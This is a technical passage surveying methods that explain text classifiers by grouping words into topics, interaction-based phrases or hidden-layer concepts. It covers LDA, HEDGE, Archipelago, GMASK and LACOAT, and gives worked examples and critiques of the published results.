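Topics from any of these methods may not match the themes a person would recognise. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, compared topics with the documents' existing categories, using as many topics as categories. On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, LDA had an F1 of 0.37, while the best of five newer models reached 0.58. On Reuters news stories, LDA reached 0.34 and none of the five got above 0.26. They left out BERTopic because it sorts documents into clusters instead of estimating mixtures of topics. They also argue that a topic's most probable words often convey little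 of its meaning, which makes it hard to label. A group's name is therefore someone's interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the group's score is right.

### Turning a topic into a score

The most direct way to score a topic is to delete all its words from the text and run the classifier again. If a phone review has log-odds of −0.8 for "positive", and +0.6 without "battery", "charge" and "hours", the battery topic scores −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4. But a broad topic may cover much of the text, and deleting it all makes the problem of unnatural inputs worse.

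Adding up existing word scores takes less computation, but the result depends on the kind of score. In the earlier example with the synonyms "superb" and "wonderful", the Shapley values add up to the pair's joint effect of 2, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.

Another method is to run the classifier on many texts, record what share of each text belongs to each topic, and fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from those shares. If the battery topic's coefficient is −4, the formula subtracts 1 from the predicted log-odds for a review that is one-quarter about batteries. The coefficient describes a trend across the corpus and may not hold for a particular review. If people who complain about batteries also tend to write "refund", the battery topic may misleadingly get a negative coefficient even though the classifier responds only to "refund".

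*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied a similar design to people, using a regression to predict the category of their judgments from BERTopic topics. The analysis left out texts that HDBSCAN had not assigned to a cluster. A classifier explanation built the same way would not cover such texts.

Topics can also describe a change to a text. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021) finds small edits that change a classifier's answer, then names the topics that each edit adds or removes. In one example, the edit replaces "chrome" with "rust". The paper explains this as adding a space topic, on the grounds that rust matters in space exploration. It seems more likely that "rust" appeared in the topic model's texts about space and that the topic is unrelated to the sentence.

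### Classifiers built on topics

Some researchers use topics as the classifier's input instead. In *Assessing the trade-off between prediction accuracy and interpretability for topic modeling*, Puerto, Kellett and colleagues (2022) sorted 258 chemistry abstracts about energetic materials, such as explosives, into four categories. They represented each abstract by LDA topics, by averaged static embeddings or by BERT embeddings, and trained the same kind of classifier on each version. A chemist on the team judged LIME's explanations of 86 test abstracts and found them logical 78% of the time with BERT, 65% with LDA and 59% with static embeddings. LIME listed single words in every case, so the study did not test whether topics are easier to follow than words.

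Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Clusters are All You Need*, had more success with the Tsetlin machine, a classifier whose decisions come from readable rules. A rule for sports might require "basketball", "winning", "team" and "olympic" to be present together. On its own, the machine knows nothing about which words are related, so they supplied that knowledge in stages:

1. Sort unlabelled news articles into 200 clusters using BERT embeddings.
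2. Train a Tsetlin machine to predict each article's cluster from its words, using only rules about words that are present.
3. Take the words that the machine relies on most for each cluster. About 20 per cluster worked best.
4. Assign each labelled text to a cluster, add that cluster's words to the text's own, and train an ordinary Tsetlin machine on the result.

On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 94.8%, close to the 95.7% of a large BERT model. On Reuters stories in 52 categories, it rose from 84.6% to 95.3%, above BERT's 94.3%. The clusters came from AG News alone but helped on all four of the other collections, which supports the claim that corpus groups carry over between documents. Accuracy also varied with the size of the clusters, and on AG News it was 92.5% with 50 clusters and 90.8% with 500.

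The rules are less transparent than they look, because step 4 adds words that may not occur in the text. A rule can therefore fire on "olympic" in an article that never mentions the Olympics. The five collections also suit the method unusually well, because the task in each is to recognise the subject, which co-occurring words reveal.

### When opposites share a group

Sentiment is harder to capture this way because "good" and "terrible" both fit the gap in "The acting was ___" and so have similar neighbours. A method based on neighbours may well put them in one group. Suppose a review praises the acting as good and calls the plot terrible, and the classifier adds +1.2 to the log-odds for "good" and −1.1 for "terrible". Deleting the group changes the log-odds by only 0.1, so the group scores +0.1 and would rank below an incidental word worth 0.3 on a heatmap.

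The score correctly measures the effect of removing both words, but it hides the two strongest influences on the decision. A reader would conclude that the classifier hardly responds to words of praise and blame. Separate scores for the two words would have shown the conflict, so grouping makes the explanation worse here. The problem can also occur with grammatical groups, but words with similar neighbours are especially likely to be opposites.

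Topics can also miss the words that matter. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (2022) describes a classifier that learns topics shared by all its documents, whatever their labels. The words it found this way, such as "production" and "actors", had more to do with the subject and less with the label.

In *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024) ran 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese social network Weibo through a content-review program from the technology company Baidu. The program rates censorship as certain only for posts that contain a blacklisted phrase, and it names the phrase, so the researchers could check which methods recovered the real reasons. The topics from an earlier method did not clearly match any of the most common phrases, while a regression on words and short phrases matched three.

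Their own method matched five. It uses a network with filters, each of which learns a pattern and measures how well every phrase of five or seven characters fits it. The network keeps each filter's best match in the post and predicts censorship from those matches. Training penalises filters that duplicate each other. Afterwards, the researchers read the phrases that fit each filter best and name the pattern. Since each filter has a single weight in the prediction, all its phrases shift the prediction in the same direction.

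The network was right about 87% of the posts, but a program had made the decisions, so this part of the study is weak evidence about human reactions. In the second part, a network used complaints to a US consumer agency to predict whether the company would respond in time. Its accuracy was 76%, barely more than the 75% from always predicting a timely response, and its F1 was 0.33. Some filters responded to subjects such as payday loans and others to grammar, such as contractions. The predictions were so weak that the patterns are best treated as ideas for an experiment, which is also how Ayers and colleagues recommend using them.

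### Grouping by label or by sign

One remedy for cancellation is to use the labels when forming the groups. Baker and McCallum (1998) did this in *Distributional Clustering of Words for Text Classification* to make a classifier smaller rather than to explain it. They described each word by how often it occurs with each label. In their data, "tire" and "steering" both occur mostly in posts to the car and motorcycle newsgroups, so replacing them with one unit hardly changes a prediction.

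The method measures the distance between two words by how much information is lost when they share an averaged profile instead of keeping their own. Suppose 70% of the occurrences of "good" are in positive reviews, compared with 10% for "terrible" and 12% for "awful", and all three words are equally common. Merging "good" with "terrible" loses an average of 0.30 bits per occurrence, while merging "terrible" with "awful" loses less than 0.001. The method would therefore merge "terrible" with "awful" long before it merged either of them with "good".

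With 50 clusters in place of 62,258 words, Baker and McCallum's classifier chose the right newsgroup for 82.1% of posts, compared with 84.2% for single words and 85.7% for 1,200 clusters. The gain depends on the data. In *Distributional Word Clusters vs. Words for Text Categorization*, Bekkerman, El-Yaniv and colleagues (2003) used label-based clusters with a stronger classifier, and the clusters beat words on the newsgroups but did slightly worse on Reuters stories and university web pages.

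Label-based clusters are less useful for explanations when there are only two labels, a drawback that these accuracy figures do not show. With 20 newsgroups, words with the same profile usually share a subject. One cluster, for example, contained "rookie", "roster" and "coaches". With only two labels, such as positive and negative, a word's profile is a single number. "Superb" would then join any word equally common in positive reviews, perhaps a popular actor's name, and the group would have no theme. It would be better to form topics first and then split each one by the classifier's predicted labels, because the true labels show how people judged the texts.

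In ProToMEx, Georgara and colleagues run LDA on records of the classifier's predictions. Each case becomes a document containing its feature values, such as "low income", and its predicted label. The label and the values typical of it appear several times in the document. A topic is then a combination of values that tends to go with a label, and several topics can apply to one prediction, each representing a separate reason.

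Georgara and colleagues tested the method only on tables of data about loans, lung cancer, wine and air quality, and on artificial tables with known patterns. They compared its topics with the features marked as influential by SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's software for estimating Shapley values. The topics missed fewer than three of these features in 87% of cases on the loan data, but in only 19% on the lung cancer data. Once trained, the method was about 20 to 30 times faster than LIME. It would need adjusting for text, because a few copies of the label would have little influence among 300 words.

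A more direct remedy is to split the scores by sign. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on text in *X-MAP*, a method for finding mistakes in spam and phishing filters. They compute SHAP scores for each message's features, such as its words, phrases and length, then separate the scores that favour "spam" from those that favour "legitimate". On each side, they sort the 200 most important features into 10 topics, grouping features whose scores tend to be high in the same messages, and add up the scores within each topic. For the mixed review above, this approach would report +1.2 and −1.1 separately.

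They then compared each message's topic totals with the average for correctly classified messages, using a distance that is 0 for identical profiles. With a simple classifier on text messages, the distance averaged 0.21 for real spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam. The distance was better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying these false alarms, but confidence tended to be better at finding missed spam. The topics clearly contain information about errors, but the comparison did not include ungrouped scores, so it is uncertain whether grouping adds any.

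A word's sign can change from one document to another, however. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) collected LIME's word scores from a classifier that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to one of the two main parties, then sorted the words by sign. The word for "the budget bill" appeared on both parties' lists, so always assigning it to one party would misrepresent some speeches. X-MAP avoids this by allowing a feature to belong to one topic when it favours "spam" and another when it favours "legitimate". A word's group then varies from message to message, which makes it harder to average scores across documents.

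## Groups taken from how the classifier combines words

Groups taken from grammar or a corpus may not match how the classifier treats the words. The alternative is to run the classifier and group words whose joint effect on its output differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Groups formed this way can differ between two classifiers that read the same sentence. Suppose one classifier has learned that "not" reverses "bad" and another simply counts negative words. A parser gives both the same phrases, while a test for joint effects groups "not" with "bad" only for the first classifier. However, the groups also change from text to text, which rules out averaging a group's score over thousands of documents, as is possible with topics. Some groups will also look odd to a reader.

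### Measuring an interaction

For two words i and j with no other words present, the interaction is

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

where v is the classifier's output on the words in brackets. For "not bad" this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 4. If the two words' effects simply added up, the log-odds would be −2.5, and the actual value is 4 higher. For the synonyms "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone raises the log-odds as much as both together, the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. A negative value here means that the words partly duplicate each other.

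A group's interaction differs from its contribution, which for "not bad" is only 1.5, and the two can even have opposite signs. If "bad" and "awful" each lower the log-odds by 2 but together lower them by 3, their contribution is −3 and their interaction is +1. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use this pair of words to criticize methods that report the interaction as the group's score, since these would highlight two negative words as positive. It makes more sense to find groups by their interactions and score them by their contributions.

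Comparing the sign of a phrase's contribution with the signs of its parts shows how the classifier combines sentiment. "Bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores +1.5, so "not" flips the sentiment from negative to positive. If "not bad" had scored −1, "not" would only have softened the negative sentiment.

Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the classifier's output. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds, with no interaction. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so on the probability scale the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. This interaction appears only because probabilities flatten out near 1. Tsang and colleagues avoid the problem by using logits, but some of the methods below use probabilities.

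In a longer text, the interaction between two words also depends on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities:

$$\phi(i,j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

As in the Shapley value, N is the set of all n units and S is a set of other units that are present. A 20-word sentence has 262,144 such sets for every pair of words, so practical methods have to approximate. Nearly all the outputs in the formula come from texts with words missing, so unnatural inputs are at least as much of a problem for interactions as for word scores.

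### Contextual decomposition

The earliest of these methods removes no words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trace a phrase's influence through the inside of an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. Their method, contextual decomposition, works as follows:

1. Choose a phrase. Split every number in the network into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which involves other words.
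2. At the input, count the embeddings of the phrase's words towards β and all other embeddings towards γ.
3. Where the network multiplies two numbers, multiply out the parts and keep only β times β in the phrase's share. If 3 = 2 + 1 meets 4 = 3 + 1, with β first in each sum, the product of 12 splits into 6 for the phrase and 6 for everything else.
4. Where the network applies a curved function σ, take the average change that β causes with γ absent and with γ present:

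$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

5. At the output, read off β's share as the phrase's score.

The formulas also handle constants in the network, which are omitted here. The average in step 4 is a Shapley value with two players. Multiplication matters because an LSTM uses it to control how much of its earlier state to keep, which is one way "not" can affect a later word.

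In "used to be my favorite", the method gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Four word-scoring methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative because their scores reflected the sentiment of the whole phrase. Murdoch and colleagues also used the interaction to measure negation, subtracting the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together. Negations of negative phrases, such as "isn't a bad film", had clearly different interactions from negations of positive phrases, such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the interactions for the two kinds of negation overlapped around zero.

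They also took film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and checked whether positive phrases scored higher than negative ones. On a scale from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation, contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and the best other method reached 0.61. The test compares scores with human labels for the phrases, so it depends on the LSTM assigning phrases the same sentiment as people do. This is reasonable to expect from a network with 87% accuracy, but a faithful method would get a lower result wherever the LSTM and the human labels differed.

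The way β and γ divide credit between a phrase and its interactions is also an approximation, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, a 2020 study that builds on the method, points out. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object more specifically that γ appears in step 4, so a phrase's supposedly separate score changes with the sentence around it. An interaction calculated from such scores therefore does not measure the extra effect of combining two independent parts.

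The sampling and occlusion method averages out the influence of the surrounding words on a phrase's score. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it uses a language model to sample other words that could appear near "very", then averages the drop in the classifier's output when "very" is removed. It works with any classifier. However, the average describes the phrase's usual effect near other words, which may differ from its effect in this review. The average is better for finding interactions, but the original surroundings seem more relevant for explaining a single decision.

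### Building phrases from the bottom up

Contextual decomposition scores any phrase but does not choose one, and even a 20-word sentence contains 210 spans. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, added a search and extended the scores to other kinds of network. They call the result agglomerative contextual decomposition, or ACD:

1. Score every word and put the scores in a queue.
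2. Take the highest-scoring entry and all those close to it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these phrases by one adjacent word in either direction. Rank each longer phrase by how much its score differs from that of the shorter one, and put it in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers the text.

In "not very good", ACD first joins "very" to "good", which makes a very positive phrase, and then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. The tree can also show where an error arose. In one review that an LSTM wrongly labelled positive, ACD found that the network classified "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative, but made a mistake when it combined them.

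The ranking in step 3 does not isolate interactions. If a classifier only adds up word weights, extending "the" to "the superb" changes the score by the full weight of "superb", so the phrase ranks highly even though its words do not interact. Subtracting the new word's own score from the change would fix this.

### HEDGE

HEDGE works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the words interact least. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, describe the algorithm:

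1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut in every current span, calculate the interaction between the two pieces that the cut would create.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every span is a single word. A text of n words needs n − 1 cuts.

Step 2 computes the Shapley interaction index from the classifier's probability for the predicted label. To save time, it uses only a few spans next to the two pieces, on the assumption that words interact mostly with their neighbours. The experiments used two neighbours, so the index averages over four sets. Padding tokens replace the missing words.

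The score in step 4 is simpler. HEDGE runs the classifier on the span alone and subtracts the highest output for any other label from the output for the predicted label:

$$\psi(\text{span}) = f_{\hat{y}}(\text{span}) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(\text{span})$$

Here ŷ is the predicted label and f is the classifier's output. If the output is a probability, "not bad" scores 0.82 − 0.18 = +0.64, "bad" scores 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76 and "not" scores 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. The phrase scores positive even though each word alone scores negative. Each score needs only one run of the classifier, so nearly all the computation goes into finding the cuts.

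The classifier labels the review "a waste of good performance" negative. HEDGE first separates "a" and "performance" from the ends, leaving "waste of good", which gets the highest score of any span in the tree. It then separates "waste" from "of good". In an LSTM, "of good" is positive by itself, so the reader can see that "waste" overrides it. For the same review, LIME highlights "waste" and contextual decomposition highlights "waste of", so neither accounts for "good".

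No parser would produce the group "waste of good", because grammar divides the review into "a waste" and "of good performance". The smallest constituent that contains both "waste" and "good" is the whole review. "Waste of good" is awkward to read, but it contains the words that determined the label.

Chen and colleagues also tried merging the two spans with the strongest interaction at each step, using the same index. In this sentence, "waste" and "good" then came together only at the top of the tree. They attribute this to the early steps, when the text is in many small pieces, the neighbour approximation is least accurate, and any wrong merge carries over to later steps. Errors in splitting from the top down are also permanent, because separated words never rejoin. Their explanation for the poor merging result is plausible, but a single example sentence is weak evidence for it.

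A more convincing example compares two classifiers on a positive review that contains the words "not a bad". BERT labelled the review correctly, and HEDGE's tree for BERT isolates "not a bad" at the first step, with a positive score. The LSTM labelled the review negative. Its tree shows no interaction between "not" and "bad", and the negative score for "bad" pushes the prediction the wrong way. The same thing happened with "never fails" in another review. These examples were chosen, but a method that uses a fixed set of phrases, such as the grammar-based LS-Tree, could show this difference only in the scores, not in the trees.

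HEDGE splits text where the interaction is lowest, not where it is closest to zero. It therefore tends to separate words that duplicate each other and keep together words whose combination supports the predicted label more than the parts would suggest. For example, if "superb" and "wonderful" stood side by side with an interaction of −2, HEDGE would separate them before separating two unrelated words with an interaction of 0. Scoring synonyms together would require a rule based on the size of the interaction, not its sign.

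### Integrated Directional Gradients

Another approach starts from rules, or axioms, that any group score should obey. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, take their groups from a parse tree, so only the scores come from the classifier. They propose eight axioms:

- No group has a negative value.
- An empty group has a value of zero.
- A group is worth at least as much as any part of it.
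- Two separate groups are together worth at least the sum of their values.
- An input that changes the output has a positive value.
- An input that never changes the output adds nothing.
- Interchangeable inputs with equal values contribute equally.
- Two networks that always give the same output get the same scores.

The method itself, IDG, uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline b to the text's embeddings x and adds up the gradients along the way:

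$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big) \cdot \hat{z}_S \, d\alpha, \qquad v(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \in M} \big|\mathrm{IDG}(T)\big|$$

The direction ẑ<sub>S</sub> has length 1 and points from b to x along only the inputs in S. M contains the units of the parse tree, down to individual embedding numbers, and Z makes the value of the whole text equal 1. A group's value therefore includes the values of all its parts. The sign of IDG(S) shows whether the group supports the label, and the value shows only how important the group is.

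Sikdar and colleagues prove that the method satisfies all eight axioms. But the axioms rule out some things that classifiers do. For example, the combined effect of "superb" and "wonderful" is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which the fourth axiom forbids. The defence of this axiom is that importance has no direction and that cooperation between inputs can only help. This holds for players who can decline to take part, but not obviously for words.

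IDG is also a flawed measure of interaction because its formula adds up the group members' separate gradient scores and divides by a length. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The inputs do not interact, but before division by Z, each has an IDG of 1 and the pair has an IDG of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

The published example hardly shows any interaction either. With the network XLNet, the words "not", "really" and "funny" in "Frenetic but not really funny." get values of 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189. The phrase "not really funny" gets 0.454, almost the same as their sum of 0.453. The full stop gets 0.138, more than "really". The method's gradient steps also pass through blends of the text and the baseline that match no real words, so the claim that it avoids unnatural inputs is doubtful. Its axioms make the scores consistent but do not ensure that they show which words the classifier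 combines.

### Archipelago

Archipelago separates finding groups from scoring them, as the "bad" and "awful" example recommends:

1. For every pair of words, measure the interaction twice, once with all the other words present and once with all of them absent.
2. Square the two results and average them. Squaring means that redundancy counts as much as negation.
3. Merge interacting pairs that share a word until no groups overlap. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "remotely", all three form one group.
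4. Score each group by the output on that group alone, minus the output on an empty text.

Step 4 gives "not bad" the same score as in the first section, +1.5. Tsang and colleagues call such groups islands because blanks surround the words while they are scored. They add their own axiom that if the output is a sum of separate functions of separate groups, each group's score should equal the value of its function. For example, if the output is x₁x₂ + x₃, the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the baseline is zero, the first two inputs form a group that scores 6, and the third scores 4. The scores add up to the output as long as inputs in different groups don't interact.

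Step 1 uses only two contexts in place of all the sets in the Shapley interaction index, so it misses interactions that appear only when some of the other words are present and others are absent. Tsang and colleagues argue that a classifier is unlikely to react in a special way to mixtures of words and meaningless blanks, but the unnatural-input problem is a reason to doubt that.

Merging is a bigger practical difficulty. Most pairs of words in a neural network interact at least a little, and a long enough chain of weak interactions would merge the entire text into one group, so someone has to set a limit. *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers that uses Archipelago for comparison, fixed the number of groups at five. Archipelago's main attraction is that it needs relatively little computation. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) rates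 it as faster than the earlier interaction methods it reviews, including contextual decomposition.

### GMASK

Some classifiers read two sentences and decide how they relate, for example whether the second contradicts the first. The important words are then usually in different sentences, where a search for spans cannot join them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, developed GMASK for this task. It learns the groups by trial and error:

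1. Select up to ten promising words with a simpler method, and choose a number of groups.
2. Give each word a probability of belonging to each group, and each group a probability of being the important one. At the start, all the options are equally likely.
3. Draw a group for every word and one group to keep. Mask all other words and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the kept words more often produce the original label. Also favour solutions that spread each sentence's words evenly over the groups and give most of the importance to a few groups.
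5. Repeat with many random draws until the probabilities settle.

The final score of word i combines both sets of probabilities:

$$\theta_i = \sum_{g} p_i(g)\, q(g)$$

Here p<sub>i</sub>(g) is the probability that the word belongs to group g, and q(g) is the importance of that group. Suppose two groups have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. A word with a 90% chance of being in the first scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a word with a 10% chance scores 0.26.

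In one test, the first sentence described a man playing an electric guitar on stage and the second described a man playing banjo on the floor. A method that scored words individually ranked "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest. GMASK put "man" and "a" in unimportant groups and kept "electric", "guitar" and "banjo", which account for the contradiction.

GMASK does not measure interactions between words. Words share a group because keeping them together preserves the label, which could also happen if their effects added up. The preference for even groups comes from the designers, not the classifier, and in training it had ten times the weight of the preference for few important groups. The output is a list of word scores, so the reader may not learn which words were grouped.

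### Adjacent or scattered groups

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, make the fullest case against restricting groups to adjacent words. Their method, HE, starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they stand. It measures the interaction by how much each group changes the other's score:

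$$\phi_{ij} = \big|A(g_i) - A^{-g_j}(g_i)\big| + \big|A(g_j) - A^{-g_i}(g_j)\big|$$

A is any existing scoring method, and A<sup>−g<sub>j</sub></sup> is the same method with group g<sub>j</sub> removed from the text. With leave-one-out, "not" scores +3.5 beside "bad" and −0.5 without it, a change of 4. "Bad" scores +2 beside "not" and −2 without it, also a change of 4. The total of 8 is twice the interaction calculated earlier because, apart from the absolute values, the usual pairwise interaction is a special case of this formula. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved this in an earlier version of the work, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*. Using another scoring method, such as LIME, produces a different tree. Ju and colleagues consider this appropriate, since scores from different methods mean different things, but the tree therefore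 doesn't depend on the classifier alone.

In the film review sentence "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", HE joins "courage" to "is inspiring". A method limited to spans would have to include the six words between them, one of which is "repression". In a sentence-pair example, the link between "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other explains why the classifier predicts that the first sentence implies the second.

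They also argue that adjacency conflicts with the design of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, because transformers compare all the words in a text with each other at once. This argument is weaker than the examples, because a network that can connect distant words doesn't necessarily do so often. Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in BERT and GPT-2 fade quickly with distance from the word being predicted. The researchers' own comparison provides better support, since a version of HE limited to adjacent groups consistently did worse on deletion tests.

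Groups of adjacent words are much easier to read than scattered ones. They form a tree that fits above the sentence, and each group looks like a piece of text. Scattered groups can't be drawn as such a tree, so HE shows only the newly merged group in each row, and the reader has to remember the others. Requiring words to be adjacent also leaves far fewer possible groups to search.

The better choice seems to depend on the task. For sentence pairs, a rule that forbids links between the two sentences excludes most of what matters. For short reviews, where the deciding phrases are often compact, spans lose less and are easier to read. A method could also search without the rule and prefer adjacent words only when the interactions are about equal, which would at least show how much less accurate the more readable groups are.

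### Speed and the Poincaré method

Searching for scattered groups takes many runs of the classifier. For a 20-word sentence, Archipelago needs about 420 runs if it reuses outputs wherever possible. HE with leave-one-out calculates 361 interactions at three runs each, or about 1,080 runs, and storing the results saves roughly half of them. Both figures grow with the square of the text's length, so Archipelago needs over 100,000 runs for a film review of 326 words, the IMDB average. When HE uses LIME for scoring, it reuses existing samples that lack the group in question instead of drawing new ones for every interaction, and it stops after ten levels.

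Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tried to remove this bottleneck with what they call the Poincaré explanation method. PE places the words in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which room grows very quickly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. It learns two such placements. One puts texts near a point that represents their label, and the other makes distances between words match their distances in a dependency tree. PE then gives every pair of words a cost that combines these positions with the drop in output when both words disappear, and joins the cheapest pairs first. On Yelp reviews it was far quicker than its rivals:

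| Method | How it builds the tree | Scattered groups? | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | cuts at the lowest interaction | no | 70.3 |
| HE with LIME | merges at the strongest interaction | yes | 20.4 |
| HE with leave-one-out | merges at the strongest interaction | yes | 16.2 |
| PE | joins the pairs with the lowest cost | yes | 2.2 |

The HEDGE figure needs some caution, because the PE study describes HEDGE as relying on random sampling, whereas the original used neighbouring spans.

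PE is fast partly because it measures different quantities. Its word scores are presented as estimates of the Shapley value, but they are leave-one-out scores. Its cost for a pair uses the joint effect instead of the interaction. Two unrelated words of praise that each add 2 to the log-odds have a joint effect of 4, so on this part of the cost PE would join them before "not" and "bad", whose joint effect is 1.5. The second placement also makes the groups depend on grammar again. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", one of PE's groups contained "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when grammar counted, but had a second "the" in place of "center" when it did not. The group with "center" is more sensible, but it does not come from the classifier's behaviour alone.

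GMASK can also be slow despite a favourable formula for its running time. Its computation grows only with the number of words times the number of groups, which is less than for any method that compares all pairs. But with BERT it took about 43 seconds per sentence pair, against 13 for LIME, because the training in steps 3 to 5 needs so many draws. With a smaller network, GMASK took 11 seconds and LIME took 20.

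## Groups taken from the classifier's hidden layers

Testing words for interactions requires running the classifier many times, and the resulting groups apply to only one text. Groups taken from hidden layers can avoid both problems. When a network such as BERT processes a text, each layer produces a new vector, or list of numbers, for each word. Clustering these vectors across a large collection of texts gives groups that, like topics, stay the same from text to text, but they come from the network itself.

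Hidden layers can also separate the uses of a word. Unlike a static embedding, a vector in a hidden layer depends on the surrounding words, so "charge" can fall into one group in a sentence about batteries and another in a sentence about prices. Some groups reflect distinctions that matter only for the task. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "entertainment" through film reviews. The word means the same in negative and positive reviews, but in a negative review it fell into a group whose words came from negative reviews 91% of the time, and in a positive review it fell into one whose words came from positive reviews 97% of the time.

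### Latent concepts in BERT

A latent concept is a cluster of word occurrences that lie close together in a hidden layer. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for them as follows:

1. Take 250,000 news sentences, or about 5 million words. Drop function words such as "the" and words that occur only once or more than ten times, which leaves about 210,000 occurrences.
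2. Run BERT on the sentences and record the vector of each occurrence in every layer. If BERT splits a word into fragments, average their vectors.
3. Start with each occurrence as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Stop at 1,000 clusters.
4. Show people the words of a cluster in their original sentences. Ask whether they form a meaningful group and, if so, what to call it.

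The cost of merging clusters A and B in step 3 is

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \bar{a} - \bar{b} \rVert^2$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of occurrences in the clusters and ā and b̄ are their average vectors. If the averages are 2 apart, merging two single occurrences costs 2, and merging two clusters of ten costs 20. Large clusters therefore stay separate unless they are very close.

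Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful. They also looked at 187 pairs of sibling clusters, and 142 pairs still made sense when combined. Some of BERT's clusters were finer than standard grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money were in separate clusters, as were land, sea and flying animals.

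The annotators used 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical (such as hyphenated words), 10 morphological (such as superlative adjectives) and one syntactic. These figures exaggerate how semantic the groups are, because they are counts of labels instead of clusters, and the annotators divided the semantic labels very finely, down to individual sports. When Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with standard grammatical tags, 30% consisted almost entirely of one part of speech, and 50% did when they used nine broad parts of speech. Step 1 had also removed function words, whose role is mainly grammatical.

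*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) found a more even balance of semantic and syntactic clusters in newer language models. Another language model labeled 46% of the clusters semantic and 45% syntactic in Llama 3.1, and 40% semantic and 53% syntactic in Qwen3. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, can leave words out, and typically only about 45% of words belonged to any cluster. This share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The method used on BERT puts every occurrence of a word in a cluster, so some of its clusters probably contain words that do not belong together.

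Both studies examined general language models, before any training to classify texts.

### LACOAT

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used latent concepts to explain individual classifications. Their method, LACOAT, works as follows:

1. Cluster word vectors from the training texts into 400 or 600 latent concepts, depending on the task. Use at most 20 occurrences of each word, but include every classification token, a marker at the start of each text whose final vector determines the label.
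2. For a new text, score each token with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, as IDG does. Keep the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total.
3. Assign each of these tokens to a latent concept, using a small classifier that has learned which vectors belong to which cluster.
4. Show the reader words or sentences from the concept, with a short summary by ChatGPT.

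In one example, BERT labelled a negative review positive. The matching concept mixed praise such as "manages to charm" with complaints such as "never quite lives up to its promise", a mix that could lead a reader to doubt the label. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" in the review corrected the label, and the new matching concept consisted of criticism.

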